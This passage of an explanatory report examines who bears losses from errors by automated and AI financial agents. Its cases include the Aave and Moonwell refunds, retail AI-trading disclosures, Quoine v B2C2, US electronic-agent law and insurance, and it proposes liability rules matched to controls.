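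"No financial incentive" is still an exaggeration, because a contractor can lose its contract and its reputation. When Chaos Labs announced that it was leaving Aave, it cited the hundreds of settings updates it delivered each month across 19 blockchains. A public failure hurts a company that uses such a record to win clients, even if the company doesn't have to compensate anyone.

Chaos Labs was not billed in March. A forum member named Frida, quoted by BeInCrypto, asked whether Chaos Labs would help fund the compensation. In *Post-Mortem*, the reply in which it accepted responsibility as the operator, Chaos Labs said the treasury would cover any remaining gap.

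Others also contributed to the error. Token holders approved a contract that limited the reference rate but not the timestamp. Ignas voted to activate the agent on 6 March, 11 days before voting to refund the people it had harmed. There is a good case for making token holders pay, since it gives them a reason to demand LlamaRisk's worst-case review before they approve another agent. But they should still make the contractor pay part of the cost.

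An organisation can deduct the money from a contractor's future fees only while the contractor still works for it. Chaos Labs has since left, and Ignas also voted for a plan to transfer its work to LlamaRisk. An organisation that wants its contractor to share losses has to agree on this with the contractor before the agent starts, for example by arranging to hold back part of the fee for a year.

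Another reply objected to the proposal's speed. TokenLogic had skipped the usual preliminary stages and gone straight to a binding vote, and the writer asked what rule or precedent allowed this. Speed benefits borrowers, but it also benefits a contractor who wants to avoid questions before the vote. A compensation rule adopted before any incident would let a protocol pay quickly and investigate afterwards.

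Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) reported similar worries about the rescue that followed the Kelp theft. Projects had committed ETH worth about $240 million to that rescue by late April. The rescuers negotiated it case by case, so nobody knows which victims of future thefts would get the same treatment.

### Moonwell's instalments

Moonwell offered its borrowers a slower and less certain refund. Under the plan described by The Cryptonomist, it would immediately repay about $310,000 of the $2.68 million in net losses from a treasury, or about 12 cents per dollar. The remaining $2.37 million would come from the protocol's fees and related income over up to 12 months. Borrowers would lose any money they didn't claim in that time.

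To repay all 181 borrowers in full, Moonwell would need to set aside nearly $200,000 a month. At $100,000 a month, they would have received 56% of their losses after a year. They would in effect be giving an interest-free loan to the protocol that had harmed them. The plan still needed a vote when The Cryptonomist described it in February, so borrowers may have received less than the $2.68 million in claims.

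The initial payment would come from the Apollo Treasury, which belonged to the holders of a separate token that had governed Moonwell's closed operation on another network. The same plan would let them exchange their tokens for the main Moonwell token. So some of the people who would pay for the error had not governed the market where it happened.

The loss calculation may also overcompensate some borrowers. It values each seized cbETH at $2,200 and subtracts only the debt the liquidator repaid, about a dollar. The borrower in the earlier example, who lost one cbETH but never repaid a $1,500 loan, would therefore claim $2,199 although she is only $700 worse off. Moonwell could avoid overpaying her by using the first $1,500 of her claim to pay off the loan.

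### What retail customers agree to

People who let an agent trade through a company's app usually have no claim to a refund. In August 2026, the comparison site Finder examined the disclosures of five companies that offer AI trading to ordinary customers and found that all five leave the risk of bad trading decisions with the customer.

| Company | What its disclosures say about errors | Protections |
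|---|---|---|
| Coinbase (Coinbase for Agents) | Customer is responsible for their trading | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size |
| Robinhood | Customer assumes all risk; Robinhood doesn't supervise the agent | Separately funded account, alert for each trade |
| Public | Customer must check the strategy and instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi | Customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Fixed rules that the customer can test on past data |
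| Webull | Customer must check orders; Webull accepts no liability | No separate sub-account described |

Robinhood's support staff can compare an instruction with what the agent did to help establish the cause, but the company doesn't promise to pay if the agent ignored the instruction. Coinbase also sells a registered advisory service, Coinbase Advisor, which has a legal duty to act in the customer's interest and asks for approval before each action. The customer still takes responsibility for the trades.

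Most of these products operate through ordinary brokerages, where other people can still intervene after a mistake. American stock exchanges have rules on clearly erroneous trades that let them cancel trades made at prices far from the market. This helps if an agent pays $900 for a $90 share, but not if it buys the wrong company's shares at the market price. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a broker fails, covers up to $500,000 of missing assets. Finder points out that it doesn't cover an unwanted trade at a solvent broker.

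An ordinary trade on Coinbase's exchange also takes place in the company's own records, so Coinbase could technically correct it. But the agent wallets described earlier send transactions to a blockchain, where Coinbase can't reverse them. Customers who use both products should therefore put tighter limits on the wallet.

In June, a House committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent places a trade. As of August, Finder knew of no public answer.

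### Quoine v B2C2

Being able to reverse a trade doesn't give a company the right to do it, as the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine discovered. B2C2 traded there with a rule-based program. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the software that supplied its exchange with prices. Orders became scarce, and Quoine's platform then wrongly flagged two customers' leveraged positions as being in trouble and began buying ETH for them at any available price.

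The only sizeable offers came from B2C2. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ETH for times when the program lacked market data, while the usual price was about 0.04. Within seconds, B2C2 sold some 309 ETH for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times what the ETH was worth. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades in its own records.

B2C2 sued, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. The exchange's terms said a filled order was irreversible. A clause about abnormal prices in a separate risk document had not become part of the contract.

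Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law, a court can undo a contract if one party knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake about its terms. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price and meant to exploit it, and the court found that he did not.

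The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the reversal stand. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. In his view, such a trader could only have concluded from a price 250 times too high that something had broken.

An operator who wants to override completed trades should therefore write that power into the contract. The clause should say which prices count as abnormal, who decides, and how quickly they must act. Without it, an operator who tries to rescue one customer can end up owing money to another, as happened to Quoine.

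The two tests would also give different results in the lending cases. Most liquidation programs act on any loan that the protocol marks as unsafe and weren't written to exploit a particular error. Under the majority's test, borrowers at Aave or Moonwell would probably have had little hope of recovering funds from the liquidators by pleading mistake. Mance's test would help borrowers at Moonwell, where a dollar bought $2,200 of collateral, more than those at Aave, where the price was wrong by less than 3%. A person who noticed Moonwell's error and then borrowed cbETH against almost no collateral would have a weaker defence than the liquidators under either test.

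The majority's reasoning fits language-model agents less well, because the court relied on the fact that B2C2's program could do only what its programmer had determined in advance. The developer of a language-model agent may have no view on what price the agent will offer next month.

### Electronic agents in American law

American law recognised contracts made by machines long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A company whose agent orders 500 laptops instead of 50 therefore can't get out of the contract just by showing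 that nobody reviewed the order.

The uniform act's rule on errors covers mistakes made by individuals, not by their software. An individual who types 500 by mistake when ordering from an automated shop can cancel if the shop gave no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly, return what they received and have not benefited from it. A company whose agent made the same error would have to rely on general contract law, including the law of mistake.

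Another part of the act rewards companies that install checks. If two companies agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company can cancel a mistaken transaction if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure. For instance, a buyer and a supplier could agree that both will compare each order with a signed purchase order. The buyer would benefit only if its agent followed the procedure. On a blockchain, cancelling the contract gives the buyer a claim for the money but doesn't bring it back.

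### Insurance

Insurers have begun to cover some AI errors and exclude others. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for claims against a business whose AI tool performs worse than expected. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wordings from the insurance data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

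Liability insurance covers what a business owes to others. If a company's agent sends the company's own USDC to a stranger, the policy may not pay, because there may be no claim against the company. Crime insurance may not pay either if the agent misread an invoice, because no crime caused the loss. A buyer should ask whether a policy covers the company's own losses, whether it counts digital assets as money, and whether it pays if nobody was deceived.

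Aave has a form of self-insurance called Umbrella, which protects lenders against bad debt. It would have paid nothing to the borrowers in March, because their liquidations left no bad debt. Ignas's log describes a later change that increased the part of a loss the treasury bears before Umbrella's backers lose anything. A deductible in ordinary insurance works the same way, and gives the customer a reason to be careful. If a company's agent can spend at most $20,000 over a weekend, a policy with a $20,000 deductible would pay nothing for overspending within that cap, but might pay if someone copied the key and emptied the account.

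### Matching liability to controls

A rule on who pays does most good when it puts the loss on someone who could have prevented it cheaply.

| Who pays | Control they then have a reason to install |
|---|---|
| The agent's owner | Spending caps, recipient lists, approval of large payments |
| The wallet provider | Checks on every route to the money, including old token approvals |
| The operator of a risk agent | A simulation before each update |
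| Token holders | A worst-case review before they authorise an agent |
| Liquidators | A test for implausible prices in their own software |

A sensible rule for agent wallets would make the owner bear losses within the limits they set and the provider bear any losses beyond them. If an agent with a $5,000 daily cap spends $12,000 in a day, the owner would bear $5,000 and the provider $7,000. Owners would still have to choose their caps carefully, and providers would have a reason to close gaps whose losses their terms now assign to the customer.

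A lending protocol could pay borrowers immediately and recover part of the cost from the operator. Even a small share could give the operator a financial reason to review updates. If Chaos Labs had been liable for 20% of the $1.03 million, a $200 review that caught 90% of faults would have saved it money on average whenever more than about one update in 930 was faulty. The first update by a new agent is surely more likely than that to be faulty. Full liability would encourage more testing, but a small company might be unable to pay, or might stop updating settings that need to change, such as price caps, which are also dangerous when out of date.

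Making liquidators return their windfalls has a larger drawback. Lenders rely on them to act within seconds during a crash, when a genuine price can look implausible. If liquidators feared a lawsuit after every sharp fall, some would wait, and bad debt would grow. It would be safer to require repayment only when the price was wildly wrong, as at Moonwell, and to have the treasury and the operator cover losses from errors like Aave's.

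The person who stops an agent also needs protection from liability. Halting the agent that managed the loan in the earlier example cost its owner as much as $8,333. If the bookkeeper who stopped it were held responsible for that loss, she would probably wait for someone else to act next time. The owner should bear the cost of any stop made in good faith, and can reduce it by arranging for someone to take over managing the loan.
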